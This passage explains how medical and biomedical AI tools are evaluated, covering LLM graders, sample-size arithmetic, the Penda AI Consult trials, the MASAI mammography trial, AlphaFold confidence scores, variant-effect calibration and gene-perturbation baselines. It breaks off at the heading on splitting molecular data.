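Testers can also give an LLM the records of real patients and have clinicians judge its answers. A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess did this with an OpenAI model in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. The team tested the model on emergency patients at three points between triage and admission, giving it only the information that the doctors had at the time (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026). The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

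The study used messy records from a real emergency department, which makes it more realistic than a test on published cases. But the comparison involved only two physicians, and someone had to decide which wrong diagnoses were nearly correct. The model was also given only text, while doctors can see and hear the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

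At five minutes per answer, clinicians would need 250 hours to review 3,000 answers, and more if two of them read each one. Developers therefore use a second LLM as a grader. Innolitics, which sells such testing, suggests that clinicians could grade 1,000 out of 10,000 reports and an LLM trained on their grades could grade the rest. The FDA's paper allows for LLM graders but would hold them to the same standard of independence as human graders.

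Independence matters because a grader can make the same mistakes as the device. If both models were trained on the same outdated guideline, the grader will mark the outdated advice as correct. A grader may also give higher scores to answers that are long, fluent, or similar in style to its own, regardless of their medical quality.

High agreement with clinicians does not rule out these problems. One Innolitics proposal called for engineers and radiologists to audit the grader, with acceptance rates above 95% as the standard. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers contain a severe error. A grader that approved every answer would agree with clinicians 99% of the time and find none of the errors. A grader that caught 80 of the errors but wrongly flagged 2% of the other answers would report 278 severe errors, nearly three times the true number, and still miss 20.

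Developers should therefore test the grader on a set of answers with many known severe errors and report how many it catches. In the main test, clinicians should read every answer the grader flags and a random sample of those it approves.

### How many clean cases a test needs

Even a perfect grader cannot show that a device never makes severe errors. As with the chest pain adviser, no severe error in 300 independent cases still allows a rate of about 1%. Statisticians call the general form of that calculation the rule of three. After n cases without a severe error, the true rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence:

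(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

To rule out a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. If one severe error occurs, they need about 4,700 cases in total. Lenz expects sample size to be a challenge for developers, and the FDA has asked for advice on it.

The cases must also be independent. Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers from each model working alone, but these came from only ten scenarios. The repeated answers show how consistently a model handles those ten scenarios, not how it would handle a new one. If a model had made no severe error in any of the 600 answers, the result would still be compatible with severe errors in up to about 26% of all scenarios. Concluding that the rate was below 0.5% would require about 600 independent scenarios.

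The rule also assumes that the graders recognise every severe error. If they catch only 80%, testers need about 3,750 apparently clean cases instead of 3,000. The result applies only to the kind of case tested, so testers would learn very little about chest pain from 3,000 clean answers about colds and rashes.

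## Testing whether patients benefit

Three thousand test answers with no dangerous advice show that a device rarely gives such advice, but not that patients benefit from it. Patients benefit only if a clinician sees the output, believes it when it is right and acts on it, and if the resulting care works better than the care they would otherwise have had.

Losses at each step add up quickly. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients whose clinicians are about to make a serious mistake, the tool flags 80 of the mistakes. The clinicians read 72 of those alerts, believe 54, and can act on 45, because the necessary test or drug isn't always available. Better care changes the outcome for one in five of these 45 patients, so the tool helps nine people. A more accurate tool that flagged 90 mistakes would help about one more. If clinicians acted on every alert they read, the existing tool would help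 about five more.

Automation bias may also lead clinicians to follow wrong outputs and harm patients who would otherwise have been fine. A randomised trial captures both effects, because it compares patients whose care includes the tool with similar patients whose care does not.

### AI Consult and the 2025 study

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its record system. Whenever an officer finishes a field such as diagnosis or medication, the tool sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow means there is advice, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer does not have to change the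 decision.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool's alert led to a diagnosis. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. His heart rate was high, so a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. One case cannot show how often the tool makes a difference.

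*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each clinic and ran it for the others without showing them its output. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer in every 14.

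The physicians could only judge what the officers had written down. AI Consult prompts officers to record more, so the notes may look better even if patients get the same care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, which fits this concern. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. When the team had LLMs grade the notes, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. LLMs may give higher ratings to notes that another LLM has influenced.

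In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and the calls reached fewer than 40% of patients.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a second team (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether AI Consult reduces treatment failure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians decided which events counted. Neither group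 knew which officers had the tool.

| | Patients analysed | Treatment failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI Consult | 4,693 | 102 | 2.2% |
| Without | 4,654 | 94 | 2.0% |

The main result was an odds ratio, which divides the odds of treatment failure with the tool by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. The figures in the table give about 1.08, slightly against the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues got 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. WEMU's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures refers to this adjusted figure, although the number of failures was higher with the tool.

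Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when one group has more patients from clinics where failure is common. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool than without it. This is because most of the patients it is used for attend the clinic with a higher failure rate. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

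In the real trial, the mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. The Pipeline clinic supplied 585 patients to the group without the tool and 90 to the group with it, while Zimmerman supplied 401 and 1,088. Agweyu and colleagues allocated officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not mention balancing the groups within each clinic, which Penda had done in the earlier study. They also do not report failures per clinic, so the uneven mix is a likely but unproven explanation for the reversal. A few officers with unusually many failures could also have contributed.

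The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

No serious adverse event among the 4,693 patients appeared to result from the tool, but by the rule of three, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about one in 1,560. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

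### Why better notes did not bring measurably better outcomes

Six Kenyan family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These are substantial improvements, but there are several reasons why they may not have shown up in patients' health.

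The most important reason is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Judging by the error reductions in the 2025 study, its raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. In the trial, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most errors therefore don't lead to a failure within two weeks, and correcting them can't prevent one. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Some benefits, such as better blood pressure control, would also take longer than 14 days to appear.

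The notes may also have improved more than the care. Correct use of antibiotics, treatment of malaria, diagnosis of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children did not differ significantly between the groups. Some comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real improvement, but the results do not confirm the physicians' better ratings.

Officers also left much of the tool's good advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, or about 92%. They considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and were neutral about the other 40. They then judged whether each officer had been justified in following the advice, or in not following it:

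| What the officer did | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

The physicians judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. In nearly all of those, the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all, and in just 15 had the officer followed it fully. The officers relied on the tool too little far more often than too much. Some may have had reasons that the notes did not show, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Some who followed the advice only partly may also have followed its most important part.

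Penda had seen the same problem in the first month of the 2025 study, when officers with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers who never saw the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach them and showed each officer how she compared with her peers, and the number of unresolved alerts fell substantially. In the later trial, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool. The trial therefore measured the effect of making AI Consult available, which may be smaller than its effect with persistent coaching.

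### How rare outcomes drive sample size

The rarer an outcome, the more patients a trial needs. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The design effect allows for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a value of 1.5. With a failure rate of 2% without the tool, the formula gives:

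| Failure rate with the tool | Patients needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 1.8% | about 219,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial for the first row, a halving of treatment failures. Their target was 9,000 patients, partly because they expected to lose touch with some. But a tool that only gives advice is unlikely to have that large an effect, and the trial had little chance of detecting a smaller, more realistic benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial to measure serious events such as hospitalisation and death, but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

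A trial can need fewer patients if it enrolls those more likely to have a bad outcome. Suppose researchers enrolled only patients with abnormal vital signs, of whom 8% had a treatment failure, and the tool reduced this to 6%. They would need about 7,600 patients to detect the reduction, compared with 32,000 for the same proportional reduction from 2%. They would have to select patients using information recorded before the officer saw any alert, because the tool changes what officers write and therefore which alerts appear later. The result would apply only to patients with abnormal vital signs.

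### MASAI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) had a clearer result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

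The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some are cancers that the radiologists overlooked, and others grew quickly after the screening. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the numbers of cancers:

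| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44.2% less to read, according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That amounts to about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

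MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether screening with AI was worse than the old method by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is below the 20% margin, the new method passed. ecancer reports that AI reduced the rate by 12%, but the confidence interval includes the possibility of no change. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, rightly calls the reduction non-significant.

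The evidence that AI increased the number of cancers found at screening is much stronger, but the increase is harder to interpret as a benefit. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 65 may be cancers that standard reading would find at the next screening. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. The panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because some small invasive cancers would never cause harm either. The next screening round would provide better evidence. If correspondingly more cancers are then found in the women who had standard reading, AI mostly found cancers earlier. Whatever the result, it would not yet show whether fewer women die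 of breast cancer.

MASAI had several advantages over the AI Consult trial. It was more than ten times as large, and its AI score automatically determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so nobody could ignore that part of the output. Because the AI replaced some of the radiologists' work, showing that women did no worse was enough to make the 44.2% reduction in reading workload worthwhile. AI Consult adds advice to care that clinical officers already give, so the case for it depends much more on improving patients' health.

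### A certified tool that saved time

Saving time is only a benefit if care stays as good. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based diagnostic tool certified for medical use in the European Union. Johannes Knitza of Philipps-Universität Marburg and colleagues have posted the results as a preprint, which is not yet peer reviewed. They asked 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, with or without the tool. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry, physicians without the tool could use any resource except language models.

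| | With Prof. Valmed | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a summary of the preprint, reports that physicians in both groups started at 22% to 23% accuracy. Looking up a case therefore improved accuracy in both groups.

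The obstacle here, unlike at Penda, was the tool's accuracy. On its own, Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in only 33.3% of cases, so physicians who followed it had little to gain. User satisfaction evidently cannot replace an outcome measure, because the physicians still became more confident with the tool, reporting an average confidence of 57% in their diagnoses, and more than 80% said they would use it again. In the 2025 study at Penda, every officer surveyed likewise said that AI Consult had improved their care.

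ALLIANCE also does not show that the tool saves time without reducing accuracy. Each group gave only about 120 answers, so by a rough calculation, accuracy with the tool could be as much as 13 percentage points lower or 10 points higher. Showing that it was no worse would take a larger trial with a margin set in advance, as in MASAI. Such a trial should also use many more than three cases, and it would need real patients to measure benefit.

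### What to randomise

Researchers can randomly assign patients, clinicians, whole clinics or the dates on which clinics start using a tool. Randomly assigning individual patients usually gives the most similar groups, and it suited the MASAI trial because the software scored each woman's mammogram separately.

Assigning patients to care with or without AI Consult would have hidden some of the tool's effect, because an officer who learned from an alert with one patient might apply the lesson to another patient assigned to care without the tool. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they were learning from it. Agweyu and colleagues therefore assigned officers, rather than patients, to work with or without the tool.

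Officers can still pass on what they learn to colleagues in the same clinic. Assigning whole clinics would largely prevent this, but would require far more patients. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit (officer or clinic) and ρ measures how similar patients within a unit are. With 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 means that ρ is about 0.0056. If ρ were the same for clinics, with 600 patients each, the design effect would be about 4.4, and the trial would need nearly three times as many patients. With only 16 clinics, the two groups could also differ considerably by chance.

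When start dates are randomized, as in the scribe trial at UW Health, other changes over time, such as a flu season, can be mistaken for an effect of the tool unless the analysis accounts for them.

Researchers can also test AI that reads medical images by having the same images read with and without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of this kind, in which one radiologist plus AI was non-inferior to two radiologists for finding cancer. This paired design needs fewer women because each is compared with herself. But it cannot show which method leads to fewer interval cancers, because doctors may act on a finding from either reading.

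### Which outcome to measure

Researchers have to choose between outcomes common enough to study and outcomes that matter most to patients. They can compare ratings of notes using only a few thousand visits, but these ratings are not outcomes that patients experience. In the analysis of AI Consult, only 31 patients were hospitalised or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without, too few for a useful comparison.

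Treatment failure was a compromise outcome. It combines several events, which gives more cases to count, but a return visit for a lingering cough then counts as much as a death. If the tool prevents serious events and leaves the common mild ones unchanged, the combined figure will barely change. Interval cancers are a better compromise for screening because screening failed to catch them in time. A general advice tool has no such obvious outcome. Agweyu and colleagues leave open which outcome would be best, since the tool isn't meant for any single disease.

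A trial that measures only patient outcomes cannot show why an AI tool failed to help. One option is to also measure whether its advice was good and whether clinicians followed it. If clinicians ignored good advice, the hospital needs to work on how they use the tool. If they followed good advice and patients did no better, the tool may be addressing errors that rarely matter.

### What SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI require

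Two guides from 2020 set out what researchers should report about AI trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which they write before the trial starts, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. Both add items about the AI system to older guides for trials in general. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, and their trial illustrates its main additions:

| What researchers should describe | In the AI Consult trial |
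|---|---|
| The exact version of the system | The May 2025 release of GPT-4o, with its settings and published instructions |
| The input data and how users supply them | What the officer types into the record, without details that identify the patient |
| The output and its role in decisions | Green, yellow or red, with advice that officers could disregard |
| The users and the expertise they need | Registered clinical officers in outpatient care |
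| Errors that the system made | The review of 1,000 red alerts |
| Whether others can get access to the system | Public instructions, a commercial model and a test version on request |

Under the guides, researchers should also report how they dealt with poor or missing input data. A published protocol lets readers check whether the researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the results. Even a complete report can leave important errors unmeasured. For example, the AI Consult review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often the tool showed a green light for a mistake.

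The version matters because suppliers often replace a system before its trial has finished. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, compared version 1.7 of an AI model with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). A hospital that applied MASAI's reading rule with a newer version could therefore get different results, even if the software had improved.

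## Testing AI predictions in biomedical research

A laboratory can often find out whether an AI prediction is wrong with one experiment and no patients, whereas the MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to compare two ways of reading mammograms. If a model predicts that a compound blocks an enzyme, a chemist can mix the two and measure how active the enzyme still is. Researchers can therefore use models that are wrong most of the time, if they test each prediction before building on it.

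Research teams can't test every AI prediction, so they have to choose which ones to test. An experiment is most useful when its result would change what the team does next, and when the team has written down beforehand which result would refute the prediction. The prediction that a compound affects an enzyme is almost impossible to refute, because many compounds have some effect at a high enough dose. If the prediction is instead that the compound at least halves the enzyme's activity at a concentration of 1 micromolar, an afternoon's experiment could refute it.

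Experiments catch false positives far more readily than false negatives, because compounds near the bottom of a model's ranking are never tested and nobody learns that they would have worked. If 2% of 10,000 rejected compounds would have worked, the team has lost 200 good ones. Testing 150 of the rejects at random would find about three, enough to show that the ranking discards useful compounds.

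### Confidence scores for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The score estimates how well the distances between that residue and its neighbours will match the real structure. To calculate the true score, testers compare those distances in the predicted and experimental structures, then average the percentages of distances that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. A pLDDT above 90 counts as very high confidence.

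The score is local, so it can be high throughout a protein even if the two halves, each correct on its own, sit at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold's other confidence measure, the predicted aligned error, covers this case. For any two residues X and Y, it estimates how far out of place X would be, in ångströms, if someone lined up the predicted and real structures at Y. When the error is low within each half but high between them, a chemist can use the shape of either half but should not design a drug to fit the gap between them.

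Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental data from protein crystals. They used 102 maps of electron density, which show where the atoms in a crystal are, and made the maps without using the published structures. They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom lay from its position in the published structure:

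| AlphaFold's confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Share of residues wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Proteins are flexible, so even two experimental structures of the same protein differ a little, and AlphaFold's errors should be judged against that difference. The residues AlphaFold was most confident about were wrong by more than 2 Å twice as often as two experiments differed by that much. Its confidence score is still informative, because errors rise steadily as the score falls.

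An error of 1 Å makes little difference to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it can ruin a calculation of how a drug fits into a pocket. Drug designers also depend on side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the main chain and often touch the drug. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed clearly from the published structure, and 7% of all side chains were plainly incompatible with the experimental data. The latter rate was also 7% among residues that the original publications had singled out as important. If errors were independent, a pocket lined by 15 residues would have about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one plainly incompatible side chain (1 − 0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.66).

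The tested proteins were also easier to predict than average. AlphaFold gave 86% of their residues a score above 90, compared with 36% of residues across all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape, so a low score there is a correct warning. The study tested AlphaFold 2, which ignores drugs, metal ions and anything else bound to the protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, models such binding partners, so these error rates may not apply to it.

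Predictions can still speed up experiments, even when they aren't good enough to replace them. *AlphaFold two years on* describes 215 crystal structures that had probably been too hard to solve by starting from a similar known structure. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction instead worked for 208 of them. A chemist who only wants to know whether a drug touches a certain residue doesn't need a full structure. She can change that residue and see whether the drug still binds as tightly. If it does, the predicted contact is probably wrong or unimportant.

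### Turning variant scores into grades of evidence

Genetic tests often reveal missense variants, DNA changes that swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Most are rare, and doctors can't act on one without knowing whether it causes disease. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, note that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database, have uncertain significance. AlphaMissense, another Google DeepMind model, scores almost any missense variant between 0 and 1, and there are more than 400 other predictors of variant effects.

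A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the variant is pathogenic (disease-causing). Clinical geneticists instead convert scores into grades of evidence, which they combine with family history, how common the variant is, and laboratory experiments. Each grade corresponds to a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such evidence is among pathogenic variants than among benign ones. Geneticists multiply the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio:

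posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Take a variant with a prior probability of 10%, which means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18.7 changes the odds to 18.7 to 9, and 18.7/(18.7 + 9) is about 68%. The same calculation for each grade gives:

| Grade of evidence | Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% |
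| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

*Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* uses this prior of 10% and this top ratio of 350. Each of the other ratios is the square root of the next one up, so doubling the points squares the ratio, and adding points multiplies the ratios. Strong and moderate evidence together make six points, which raise the probability from 10% to 90%, the usual threshold for calling a variant "likely pathogenic", while strong evidence alone leaves it well short of that threshold.

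This sum is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Two predictors that learned from the same protein sequences tend to make the same mistakes, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence. A laboratory that ran ten predictors and reported the most alarming score would also exaggerate it. ClinGen, the American body that sets these recommendations, therefore tells laboratories to choose one predictor in advance and stick to it.

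Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) determined which scores earn which grade in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, using variants that ClinVar already listed as pathogenic or benign. For each possible score, they used variants with similar scores to estimate the probability that a variant was pathogenic. They then checked the resulting thresholds on variants from the following year. A variant needs an AlphaMissense score of at least 0.792 for supporting evidence, 0.906 for moderate and 0.990 for strong. The developers' own threshold for "likely pathogenic" is 0.564, which earns no points. The default threshold for ESM1b, a protein language model, also earns none. Both predictors, and a third called VARITY, could reach the strong grade for at least some variants, but they were at best modestly better than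 the four older tools that ClinGen already recommended.

Even strong computational evidence that a variant is pathogenic is not enough for a diagnosis. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* found that each older tool typically identified one variant per study participant with strong evidence of pathogenicity. Of the variants ClinVar had already classified, only 12% to 29% were listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, depending on the tool, 7% to 10% were listed as benign or likely benign, and most of the rest were listed as uncertain.

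A threshold that is right on average across all genes can also be wrong for one gene. In *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*, researchers calibrated AlphaMissense for BRCA1 alone, a gene in which harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and found that scores of 0.65 or less were evidence that a variant was benign. A BRCA1 variant with a score of 0.6 would therefore be likely pathogenic by the AlphaMissense developers' threshold, get no points under the calibration across all genes, and have evidence of being benign under the calibration for BRCA1.

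Genes also differ in how often their variants cause disease. Chen and colleagues estimated this prior probability for 648 genes and found a range from almost 0% to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18.7 would raise a prior of 32.2% to 90%, but a prior of 1% to only 16%. They therefore set separate thresholds for each gene. For MSH2, which is linked to inherited bowel cancer, a predictor called REVEL gave evidence in the correct direction for 93% of known variants, up from 53% with thresholds shared by all genes. The improvement was less certain for AlphaMissense. The new thresholds did at least as well in 64 of 98 genes, which could be due to chance. Only 132 genes, about 3% of disease genes, had enough known variants for this approach. For the others, the team pooled variants from parts of different proteins where the predictors behaved similarly. The study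 is still a preprint.

Specialists disagree about how much weight computational predictions should carry in clinical decisions. In *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) argue that predictions cannot replace experiments in these decisions, and describe computational evidence as supporting only. That limit is out of date, since ClinGen now accepts strong evidence from calibrated tools, and Bergquist and colleagues consider such evidence comparable to a laboratory assay for some variants. But İlgen and colleagues are right that no predictor shows what a variant does in a cell. Calibrated tools also don't exist for every kind of variant. *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification* reports that none of the predictors calibrated for small insertions and deletions met the standard set for missense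 tools.

Assays need calibrating as well. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* converts results from 61 sets of laboratory experiments on 37 genes into the same points used for predictions, so a laboratory can weigh both kinds of evidence on one scale.

### Gene perturbation models and simple baselines

Models of whole cells have a harder task than variant predictors, which can be calibrated against thousands of known answers. In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch a gene off or turn it up and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so developers have trained large models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

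Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with deliberately crude alternatives. In one test, the models had to predict what happens when biologists turn up two genes at once. The models had already seen the effect of turning up each gene alone. The crude alternative simply added the two effects:

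predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

If turning up gene A raises a third gene's reading by 2 and turning up gene B raises it by 1, the sum of their effects predicts a rise of 3 when both are turned up. All seven models had larger errors than this sum. By design, the sum cannot predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't explain. Biologists most want to find these interactions, which appeared in about 4% of the readings. But the models were no better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

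The researchers also tested the models on genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None of the models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the training perturbations. A linear model trained on perturbations in another type of cell did best, which suggests that the right data helped more than a larger model. The researchers invited the models' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that they misused the models. However, they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

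The main reply was that the scoring was at fault. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint by Miller and colleagues, tested 13 measures of accuracy on 14 datasets. A good measure should give a high score to a positive control that resembles the true answer and a low score to a negative control with no useful information. Several popular measures barely separated the two. On measures that separated them well, the deep models beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes even the sum.

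One popular measure compares predicted and observed changes relative to untreated cells. According to workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (2025), this inflates scores when perturbed cells differ systematically from untreated ones. If almost any perturbation slows a cell's growth, for example, the average effect of perturbations will look like a good prediction for every gene. *Systema*, a framework by Viñas Torné and colleagues, instead measures how well a prediction captures the differences between one perturbation and the others. In its tests on ten datasets, simple averages still did about as well as established deep-learning models.

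Later results have narrowed the dispute without settling it. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. Across all genes, most predictions for unseen perturbations had a correlation above 0.95 with the measured values. But a weak perturbation leaves most genes unchanged, so predicting no change would also score well. When the methods had to identify the genes that changed most, the best one, PerturbNet, had an average overlap of 0.56 with the true set, and most others did much worse. Simple baselines remained highly competitive at predicting the effects of perturbing pairs of genes, and no method reliably predicted how a new type of cell would respond. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) also reports that a method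 without neural networks did as well as deep models on four datasets.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail* offers the most helpful explanation so far by analyzing each perturbation separately. It finds that baselines almost solve about 40% of cases but leave about 30% largely unexplained. Deep models did better on the unexplained cases, which mostly involve unusual responses. They predicted which genes would respond and in which direction, but not by how much. An average over all cases hides this advantage because the easy cases outnumber the hard ones. A biologist looking for an unusual response may therefore have good reason to use a deep model even if it performs worse than a simple average overall. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

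*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that the models it studied were reliable when the true response resembled one in their training data. A team can estimate a prediction's reliability before doing any experiment by measuring how close the predicted response is to the nearest training response. However, a prediction that closely resembles a known response is also less likely to teach researchers anything new. A team might therefore use close predictions in place of some experiments and treat distant ones as guesses, testing the few that would matter most if correct.

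### Splitting molecular data

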